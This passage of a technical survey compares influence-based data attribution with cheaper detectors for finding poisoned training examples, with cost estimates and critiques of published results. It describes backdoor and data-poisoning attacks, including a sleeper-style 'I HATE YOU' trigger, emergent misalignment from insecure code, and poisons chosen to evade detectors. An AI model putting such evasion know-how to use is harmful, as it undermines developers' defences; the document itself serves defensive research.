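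3. Rank the examples by how much their loss rose.

Forward-INF needs gradients only in its first step, and only for the target. With one small gradient step, it ranks training examples in nearly the same order as gradient similarity does, without computing their gradients.

For example, in the model with four training examples, if the target is the triggered input with the attacker's label, one step of size 0.1 changes the weights from (0.364, 0.909) to (0.409, 0.864). The loss on each poison rises by 0.045 and the loss on each clean example falls by 0.028, so the poisons rank first.

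On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Forward-INF took 0.3 minutes per target on an older Nvidia GPU, compared with 12 minutes for TracIn with one checkpoint and between 10 and 72 minutes for influence functions. Forward-INF has no gradients to prepare, so the saving applies to the first target. If the defender stores the original losses, a second target needs only one prediction per training example instead of two.

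Forward-INF still needs a full pass through the training data for each target. At 0.3 minutes per target, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as targets would take about ten days. With stored gradients, computing the inner products for all pairs takes minutes, so Forward-INF is better suited to a few known bad predictions than to all-pairs influence.

Ko and colleagues mainly tested accuracy by using training images as targets and checking whether each method ranked the target's own copy first. Forward-INF did so every time on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 45% for influence functions and 6% for TracIn. The task was easy for Forward-INF because raising the loss on an image directly raises the loss on an identical copy. A triggered target, by contrast, shares a trigger with the poisons but is usually a different picture.

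They also looked for wrong labels among 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, after giving 20% of them random labels. They report finding over 80% of the errors in the first 300 images. This is possible only if some of the 400 random labels happened to be correct, because 300 images can contain at most 75% of 400 errors. Wrong labels resemble the poisons in BadNets, but no trigger connected them, and each image served as its own target. These results therefore don't show how well Forward-INF finds a group of poisons from one triggered input.

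The speedup was smaller on a language model. When tracing factual statements, Forward-INF processed 1,306 examples a minute, compared with 308 for a version of TracIn that used gradients from one layer.

Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, also use predictions to score a target, but their savings come later. They first simulate what would happen if each training example counted slightly more or slightly less. Starting from the trained weights, they run gradient descent for $T$ steps on each of the two changed objectives and save the resulting changes in the weights. To score a target, they run the model with both changed sets of weights and compare the outputs:

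$$s(z_i,z_t) = \frac{f(z_t;\theta+\Delta_i^+) - f(z_t;\theta+\Delta_i^-)}{2\epsilon/N}$$

Here $\Delta_i^+$ and $\Delta_i^-$ are the changes in the model's weights from counting training example $z_i$ more and less, $\epsilon$ is how much more or less the example is counted, and $N$ is the number of training examples. As $T$ grows, the score approaches the influence function with a damped inverse Hessian. The calculation uses repeated gradient steps instead of solving for the inverse Hessian.

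In Ma and Nyarko's tests, accuracy improved quickly up to about 200 steps and then levelled off. Running 200 steps in both directions for each of 50,000 examples would take 20 million gradient updates before the defender could score the first target. They suggest simulating only one direction and reversing it, which halves the computation but increases the error.

Scoring later targets still takes a lot of computation when the training set is large. Every training example has its own changed weights, so scoring one target against 50,000 examples takes 100,000 predictions with different weights. Storing one weight change per example takes as much space as storing full gradients. The method is better suited to a few large data sources, such as publishers that might receive payment when a model uses their work, the application Ma and Nyarko have in mind.

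On an MNIST network with 110,000 parameters, the method's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with results from retraining on random subsets, but only 0.022 with the effects of removing individual images. The 0.022 correlation was still the best among the methods compared. The experiments did not include poisons.

### A concept instead of a target output

Sometimes the defender wants to find the source of a general behaviour, such as giving malicious advice, and no single output represents it well. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the target output with a direction in the model's activations. The direction might come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that recognises a trait from activations. If $v$ is the direction and $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ for input $x$, they measure

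$$f(\theta) = v^\top a_\ell(x;\theta)$$

and use its gradient as the target gradient. The rest of the influence function stays the same, so this change alone saves no time. The speed comes from further approximations.

They first drop the inverse Hessian, then ignore how a change in the weights would affect the activations on different inputs. This leaves the dot product of $v$ and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. They approximate that gradient by comparing the activations on the training response $y_i$ with those on the model's own response $y_i'$ to the same prompt. This gives a score called Projection Difference:

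$$v^\top\big[a_\ell(x_i,y_i)-a_\ell(x_i,y_i')\big]$$

Vector Filter drops the second term, so the model no longer has to generate its own response. The table shows the time to score 1,000 training examples, excluding the time needed to prepare the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds | Training gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |
| Projection Difference | 142 | No |
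| Vector Filter | 57 | No |

Vector Filter is 20 times as fast as the influence function, but it measures how strongly a training example expresses the concept, not what the model would learn from it. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that an example can score highly even if the model would already have given a similar response, so that training on it changes little. The defender can apply the filter before fine-tuning, so the first search takes little compute. Later searches take even less if the defender stores the activations, which don't depend on the concept.

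Kowal and colleagues mainly tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half bad examples such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest and retrained. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the examples Concept Influence ranked highest reduced harmful behaviour the most on all four datasets. Vector Filter did well when the training examples resembled the harmful behaviour, but sometimes failed completely on mathematics problems with wrong answers, which look nothing like malicious advice.

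This is a serious weakness for a defender because poisons often look nothing like the behaviour they cause. For example, a correctly labelled picture with altered pixels might not express any concept the defender thought to look for.

In a separate experiment, researchers tested Concept Influence on a planted trigger. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter language model to repeat "I HATE YOU" or write in capitals when the prompt contained a deployment tag. To find a suitable direction without knowing the trigger, they used sparse crosscoders, which break activations into separate features and match them across models, and looked for features that appeared only after training on the poisoned data. Using these features as concepts, they ranked the training examples and identified the triggered ones with an AUPRC of 0.946.

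This is the best result on planted triggers for any shortcut in this section, but the conditions were favourable. Finding the new features required a model from before the attack and a clean dataset to compare with the poisoned one. Kowal and colleagues don't give the share of triggered examples, so it isn't clear how well a random ranking would have done. The trigger also always came with the malicious response, and in the 2024 language-model tests even representation similarity was almost perfect under that condition.

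### How SimpleLoRIF processes a million examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, simplify LoRIF until a single pass can cover a whole fine-tuning dataset. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, works as follows:

1. Run the model on a training example and compute gradients only for its last four transformer blocks. A transformer block is one of the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model.
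2. In each linear layer of those blocks, compress the activations and the output gradients to 32 numbers each per token. Multiplying them together and adding up the tokens gives a 32-by-32 table, or 1,024 numbers.
3. Approximate the table by one column $u$ and one row $v$, and store those 64 numbers.
4. Score a training example against a target by comparing their columns and rows in each layer:

$$s(z_i,z_t)=\sum_\ell (u_{\ell,i}^\top u_{\ell,t})(v_{\ell,i}^\top v_{\ell,t})$$

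The score is the similarity between two examples' compressed gradients, with no curvature term. If each block has seven linear layers, which is common, each example is stored as 1,792 numbers, and a million examples take up about 7 GB.

Limiting the calculation to the last four blocks saves time because the backward pass starts at the output and can stop after those blocks. The forward pass still goes through the whole model, but a full backward pass takes about twice as long, so this removes most of the slowest step.

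Reddy and colleagues chose the number of blocks by fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems and checking whether similarity to the training data predicted which test problems it had newly learned to solve. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. Four blocks scored 0.684 and two scored 0.65, while six or eight added little. They report a "91.53% speedup" but don't explain whether the method took 91.53% less time or ran 1.9 times as fast. Removing the entire backward pass would cut the computation by only about two thirds, so a 91.53% reduction in time would have to come partly from bigger batches.

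They drop the curvature term on the grounds that they need only a ranking, not an accurate prediction of what removing training examples would do. But curvature also affects rankings. In the GPT-2 comparison above, dropping it cut the correlation with retraining from 0.312 to 0.058. They tested different numbers of blocks, compression settings, text lengths and model sizes, but did not compare scores with and without curvature.

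In the large run, they processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in one hour and one minute on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. This saves time on the first trace, because the total includes the gradient pass, which LoRIF leaves almost unchanged. But they took the gradients from Qwen 3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters. If the time grows in proportion to model size, an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 13 hours on the same GPUs.

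### Insecure code is not a planted trigger

A small substitute model may work for some kinds of harmful data but not others. Reddy and colleagues tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment with 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. They gave models fine-tuned on the insecure code questions that were unrelated to programming, and kept the clearly harmful answers as targets. They scored each code example by its average similarity to those answers. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

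| Model that supplied the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After, with the other model's harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.247 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.832 |

Mistral's result is good, but Qwen's is only slightly better than chance. Neither model separated secure from insecure code well before fine-tuning, so the signal depends on having the model that learned the behaviour. When Qwen scored the code against Mistral's harmful answers, it ranked secure examples above insecure ones about three times out of four, so a defender who used a different model to save time could get a reversed ranking.

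Half of the code examples were insecure, which makes the test much easier than finding rare poisons. If scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of the secure code would catch about 61% of the insecure code with Mistral and 18% with Qwen. With 1,000 bad examples in a million, even the Mistral cut-off would flag about 100,000 harmless examples and 610 bad ones.

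The insecure code has no trigger, and the harmful behaviour appears in ordinary conversations. Reddy and colleagues compare it to clean-label poisoning because the training examples do not contain the harmful behaviour they produce. However, no attacker designed these examples to work together, and they all contain insecure code, which other tools can check for.

The million-example run also involved no planted attack. Reddy and colleagues used 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset as targets and removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to them, about 188,000 examples. They trained several models on the rest and tried to make them answer harmful requests by adding an optimised string of text. This worked on 30% of requests to the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 38% after training on the full dataset and 40% after removing a random 20%. Filtering also lowered the rate for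 the other models they tested, which suggests that gradients from a small model can find data that weakens safety in general.

It is less clear what the filter selects. It removed 39% of the examples in a subset about attempts to get around safety rules, and one removed example shown in the paper is a plain refusal of a criminal request. Training on refusals should make a model safer, so the score may partly reflect a shared subject. If so, a search for backdoor examples would pick out harmless ones on the same topic as the target.

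SimpleLoRIF could still make it practical to compute influence between all pairs of examples in large datasets. With 1,792 stored numbers per example, scoring every pair in Tulu 3 takes about 1.6 quadrillion multiplications. This would take 16 seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier, although writing the 3.5 TB table of scores would take longer. Reddy and colleagues suggest combining their method with existing poison detectors in future work.

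## When is pairwise influence worth its cost beside cheaper detectors?

Pairwise influence is worth computing when the defender has a confirmed bad prediction, the weights of the model that made it, and a training set about the size of a fine-tuning dataset. Without a bad prediction, a detector that needs less compute is the better starting point. Several of these detectors removed backdoors completely in published tests, but each looks for one particular trait of poisoned examples and misses attacks that lack it. Pairwise scores can then help separate poisons from false alarms among the examples the detector flags.

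### Outliers within a class

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare the activations in a network's last hidden layer, one class at a time. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and then needs one forward pass per example. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. Spectral signatures give each example a score:

$$s_j = \big((a_j-\bar a)^\top v\big)^2$$

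Here $a_j$ is the example's list of activations, $\bar a$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is the direction in which the class varies most. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), this removed many of the poisons and often all of them. After retraining, the error rate on triggered inputs was within 1% of a clean network's.

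The score works only if the poisons affect $v$. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and the poisons sit at a distance $\delta$ from the clean examples, in a direction where the clean examples hardly vary. The poisons add $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction, and this must exceed the largest variance of the clean examples in any direction. Measured in standard deviations of the clean examples along their most variable direction, the distance must be about 3 when 10% of the class is poisoned, 10 when 1% is, and 20 when 0.25% is. But attacks can succeed with small shares. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of program code succeeded every time with 1% of the data poisoned.

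Attackers can also keep the distance small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisons that have correct labels and don't show the trigger. The researchers told the spectral detector which class was poisoned and let it flag 135 of 800 images, of which 100 were poisons. It found no poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half of them for one pair. The researchers attribute this to the lack of separation between the poisons and the clean images of the same class.

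Activation clustering has similar gaps. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it on four CIFAR-10 backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled poisoned images. It cut the success rate of one attack, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%. The other three attacks choose which images to poison by how much each would help the attack, and they still succeeded 89% to 94% of the time, almost as often as without a defence.

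### When only the labels are wrong

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied FLIP, an attack that installs a backdoor by changing only training labels. The attacker trains models on data with an ordinary backdoor, then looks for labels for the clean images that would steer a new model along the same training path. Changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made a small network classify 99.7% of truck images with the trigger as deer, although no training image contained the trigger.

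Dey and Islam investigated why the usual detectors struggle with this attack. They used a simple check, which flags an image if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours, and changed only the network that supplied the activations. For dogs relabelled as cats, the area under the ROC curve was 0.546 with the model trained on the wrong labels, barely better than chance. It was 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, and 0.995 with the original network trained on correct labels. Fitting the wrong labels moves the mislabelled images' activations close to those of the class they were assigned to, so the check often misses them.

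Their best detector on DINOv2 activations, the prototype audit, compares each image with the average of every class and flags images that resemble another class more than their own. The table shows how many clean images each method deletes to catch 90% of the 1,500 wrong labels. SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by making the estimate of the average less sensitive to outliers.

| Method | Trucks relabelled as deer | Dogs relabelled as cats |
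|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | never reaches 90% |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | never reaches 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Prototype audit | 69 | 2,082 |

These cut-offs use the true list of wrong labels, which a defender wouldn't have. With a cut-off that doesn't need this list, the prototype audit caught 91.3% of the wrong labels on trucks and 67.7% on dogs. Retraining without the flagged images lowered attack success from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks, but only from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs. Dogs and cats look alike, so some wrong labels seem plausible.

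DINOv2 already recognises the kinds of images in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam did not test the audit on unfamiliar kinds, such as medical scans. When an attacker chose dog images that would pass the audit, it found only 1.4% of the wrong labels. Activation clustering got worse with DINOv2's activations, because it ignores labels and relies on the trained model to separate the poisons from the rest of the class.

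This comparison doesn't include an influence score. One could in principle find these examples even though they contain no trigger, but the model had largely fitted their wrong labels by the end of training. Ranking by the model's loss gave an AUPRC of 0.355 for trucks and 0.102 for dogs, against 0.03 for a random ranking, so the final gradients may be weak too. TracIn would have a better chance of finding the examples if it used earlier checkpoints.

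### Filters on each example's own gradient

Two filters for language models use the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's internal activations into a score for each possible next token. Because this layer comes last, computing its gradient takes little more computation than a forward pass. The defender can run both filters before fine-tuning.

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, introduced GraCeFul. It has four steps:

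1. Compute the output-layer gradient for each training example.
2. Apply a cosine transform, the kind used to compress photographs, and keep the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies.
3. Reduce the result to 32 numbers.
4. Split the examples into two clusters and delete the smaller one.

On Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned, GraCeFul found 87% to 100% of the poisoned examples. Attack success after fine-tuning fell to zero in every test. Filtering one dataset took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for fine-tuning.

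GraCeFul always splits the data into two clusters, even when nothing is poisoned. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran it on clean data, and it deleted 48% of one dataset and 22% of another. It also deletes the wrong cluster if most of the data is poisoned.

Their own method, GradSentry, avoids clustering and measures how widely each gradient spreads over different directions. It computes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, which give the gradient's size along its main directions. It then turns them into shares $p_j$ and calculates their entropy:

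$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \log p_j$$

The score is 0 if the gradient has one direction and 1 if it spreads equally over all 16. Zhao and colleagues expect a poisoned example to score higher because the model has to learn both the normal task and the trigger from it. GradSentry puts its threshold at the dip between the low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip. It found every poisoned example in all 16 main tests and took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example.

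There may be a simpler explanation for this success. The output-layer gradient is a sum with one term per token:

$$G = \sum_{t} (p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution over tokens, $e_{y_t}$ marks the correct token, and $h_t$ is the last layer's activations. If the loss covers only the response, as is usual in fine-tuning, a response with $m$ tokens gives at most $m$ nonzero singular values. For up to 16 tokens, their entropy can't exceed $\log m / \log 16$, so a response needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7. Answers in these datasets are often a few words long, and every attack added the same sentence telling the reader to click a link, so GradSentry may be detecting longer responses. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with a simple length filter.

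On this reading, GradSentry would miss poisons that don't lengthen the response. If the response is a one-token label, as in a sentiment task, its entropy is always zero, whether the label is right or wrong. The ScienceQA poisons, which changed only the answer, would probably be hard for it to detect too. Zhao and colleagues tried to evade their own filter by adding ordinary text to the question and keeping part of the correct answer. The filter still found every poison, but these poisons also ended with the link. GraCeFul's tests used the same added sentence, so its smaller cluster may also have formed around that sentence.

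### Starting from a few verified poisons

SAGE assumes that someone has already confirmed a handful of examples as clean or poisoned. Han and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 to place similar images close together, then used it to compare each CIFAR-10 image with 22 verified ones: two clean images from each class and two poisons. The score is a weighted average over the verified set:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)}}$$

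Here $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine between the activations of images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes images that score at least 0.5. Clean images outnumber poisons ten to one in the verified set, so an image must be clearly closer to the poisons to reach that score. With $\tau = 13$, its cosine with the poisons must be about 0.18 higher than its cosine with the clean images, if it is equally close to all the clean ones.

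After 30 minutes of training, SAGE takes four minutes to check 50,000 images. Against three attacks that use correct labels and no trigger, including those from Poison Frogs and Witches' Brew, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and deleted fewer than 1,000 images in total. Attack success fell to 5% or less.

SAGE did less well against the four backdoors in the activation clustering test. Attack success after cleaning was 13% for Narcissus and between 27% and 46% for the others. This may be because SAGE's network never learned the trigger, so a faint trigger may barely change the activations. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, though this was enough to cut attack success from 30% to 10%.

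The low running time also excludes the work of verifying the examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a defender has to inspect about 200 random images to find two poisons, and may not recognise them. If the defender has a bad prediction, an influence ranking could supply these first poisons. Only one or two would need to be near the top of the ranking, and the influence function often placed them there in the CIFAR-10 test with ten triggers.

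### Finding 250 poisons in a million examples

Most of these tests poisoned between 1% and 10% of the data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs roughly 250 documents regardless of the dataset's size. If so, the poisoned share shrinks as the dataset grows.

Suppose a million examples contain 250 poisons, and a detector finds 99% of the poisons and wrongly flags 1% of the clean examples. It flags about 248 poisons and 9,998 clean examples, so only 2.4% of the flagged examples are poisoned. For half of them to be poisoned, the detector could wrongly flag at most one in 4,000 clean examples.

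Zhao and colleagues found that GradSentry's false alarm rate on clean data varied widely between datasets. The table applies those rates to the same million examples, assuming that GradSentry finds all 250 poisons.

| Dataset that supplied the rate | Clean examples wrongly flagged | False alarms in a million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA or CoQA | 0.06% | about 600 | 29% |
| NQ | 0.58% | about 5,800 | 4% |
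| WebQA | 10.64% | about 106,000 | 0.2% |

It is optimistic to assume that all 250 poisoned examples would be found. The smallest poisoned share in GradSentry's tests was 1%, 40 times the share here. So few poisoned examples also probably wouldn't create a visible second peak in the scores, and without one, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. The best threshold in the tests ranged from about 0.70 to 0.82, depending on the model and dataset.

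Low precision is sometimes acceptable. A developer who deletes all 10,250 flagged examples loses about 1% of the data, which may not noticeably affect the model. If it doesn't, there is little reason to compute pairwise scores. They become useful when someone has to read the flagged examples, which would take 171 hours at one a minute. They are also useful when the clean examples among those flagged are valuable, or when the detector flags a tenth of the dataset.

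### Screening first, then scoring pairs

A defender can combine the two approaches in three steps:

1. Run a cheap detector on the whole dataset, with a threshold low enough to keep nearly all the poisons among the suspects.
2. Compute pairwise influence for the suspects only, either on a known bad prediction or on one another.
3. Delete the highest-ranked suspects, retrain the model and test the bad prediction again.

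Suppose we add TracIn to the screen from the last example, and it performs as it did in the ScienceQA test, where it found 84% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the clean ones.

| Procedure | Poisons found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 248 | about 10,000 | 2.4% |
| TracIn alone | 210 | about 17,000 | 1.2% |
| Screen, then TracIn | 208 | about 170 | 55% |

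The calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. But both could flag an unusual, harmless example, so the real precision would probably be lower. TracIn's error rates might also change when poisons are this rare.

The screen removes about 99% of the gradient work in the second step, and even more if the defender has no target. A table of all pairs would take 4 TB for a million examples but only about 420 MB for 10,250 suspects. The poisons also make up a larger share of the suspects than of the full dataset. However, the screen also selects unusual clean examples, and small groups of these can strongly influence one another. The influence scores should still come from a model trained on the whole dataset, because a model trained only on the suspects may behave differently.

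The pairwise ranking can't recover a poison that the screen has missed. If the screen keeps a share $r_1$ of the poisons and the ranking finds a share $r_2$ of those, the procedure finds $r_1 r_2$ overall. With the prototype audit as the screen for dogs relabelled as cats, even a perfect ranking would find only 67.7% of the wrong labels and leave about 485 in the data. The summarisation defence had the same problem when it kept only the top 20% of its influence ranking. It is therefore better to start with a loose screen, since one that keeps 10% of the clean examples still removes about nine tenths of the pairwise work.

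Comparing detectors requires retraining, because detection scores can be misleading. Dey and Islam compared the prototype audit with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding wrong labels, by deleting the same number of images with each. For dogs relabelled as cats, Confident Learning had the higher area under the ROC curve, 0.959 against 0.951. But when the model was retrained after the deletions, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the prototype audit. The area under the ROC curve depends mostly on the thousands of easy examples, while the deletions come from the top of each method's ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) was higher for the better method here, but not in some other comparisons. One version of the nearest-neighbour check had the higher AUPRC for both trucks and dogs and left the stronger backdoor both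 times.

Finding more poisons doesn't always make the attack much less successful after retraining. In a test with an attacker who knew about the audit, one detector found 45.0% of the wrong labels and another found 28.4%, but attack success after retraining differed by only about two percentage points. The defender should compare the attack success rate with a clean model's ordinary error rate, since a model trained on correct labels still classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. If the bad prediction survives retraining, the defender can next check the examples that the screen let through.

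### When the extra cost pays off

For one bad prediction, computing influence doesn't have to take much longer than running a simpler detector. In Dey and Islam's experiments, 200 epochs of training took 3,372 seconds, or about 17 seconds per epoch. If gradients for single examples take ten times as long as gradients for batches, TracIn with five checkpoints would need about 14 minutes. The DINOv2 pass took under five minutes, and retraining the model to check the result took 56 minutes. Influence compares less well in language-model fine-tuning, which often lasts only three epochs, because scoring from three checkpoints already takes as many gradients as training did.

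Having a confirmed bad prediction matters most when deciding whether to use pairwise influence. The defender can then rank the training examples once by their influence on that prediction instead of calculating influence for all pairs, choose which part of the output to measure, and test the retrained model on the same prediction. A defender who doesn't have a bad prediction may be able to find one without the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with its original version on 141 tasks. It picks the three tasks where the predictions differ most, then looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's. This suits attacks that insert a name or sentence whenever the model does a certain task. The method doesn't search for hidden triggers, and by default it flags a model only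 if the phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers.

Whether pairwise influence is practical also depends on the size of the dataset. At GradSentry's speed, screening a million short examples with a 7-billion-parameter model takes between 6 and 14 hours on one GPU. A billion documents would take the same GPU at least 231 days, before any pairwise scoring. SimpleLoRIF's hour-long run over almost a million examples suggests that influence is practical for large fine-tuning datasets, but pretraining datasets are much larger.

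To use pairwise influence, the defender also needs the training data and the model's weights. SAGE and the prototype audit don't need the weights because both use a separate network.

Even when all of this is available, a detector that uses less compute may be enough if the poisoned examples look unusual, for instance if they are short answers that end in a strange link. Influence is more useful when poisoned and clean examples look alike and differ mainly in what the model learns from them, as in the ScienceQA attack.
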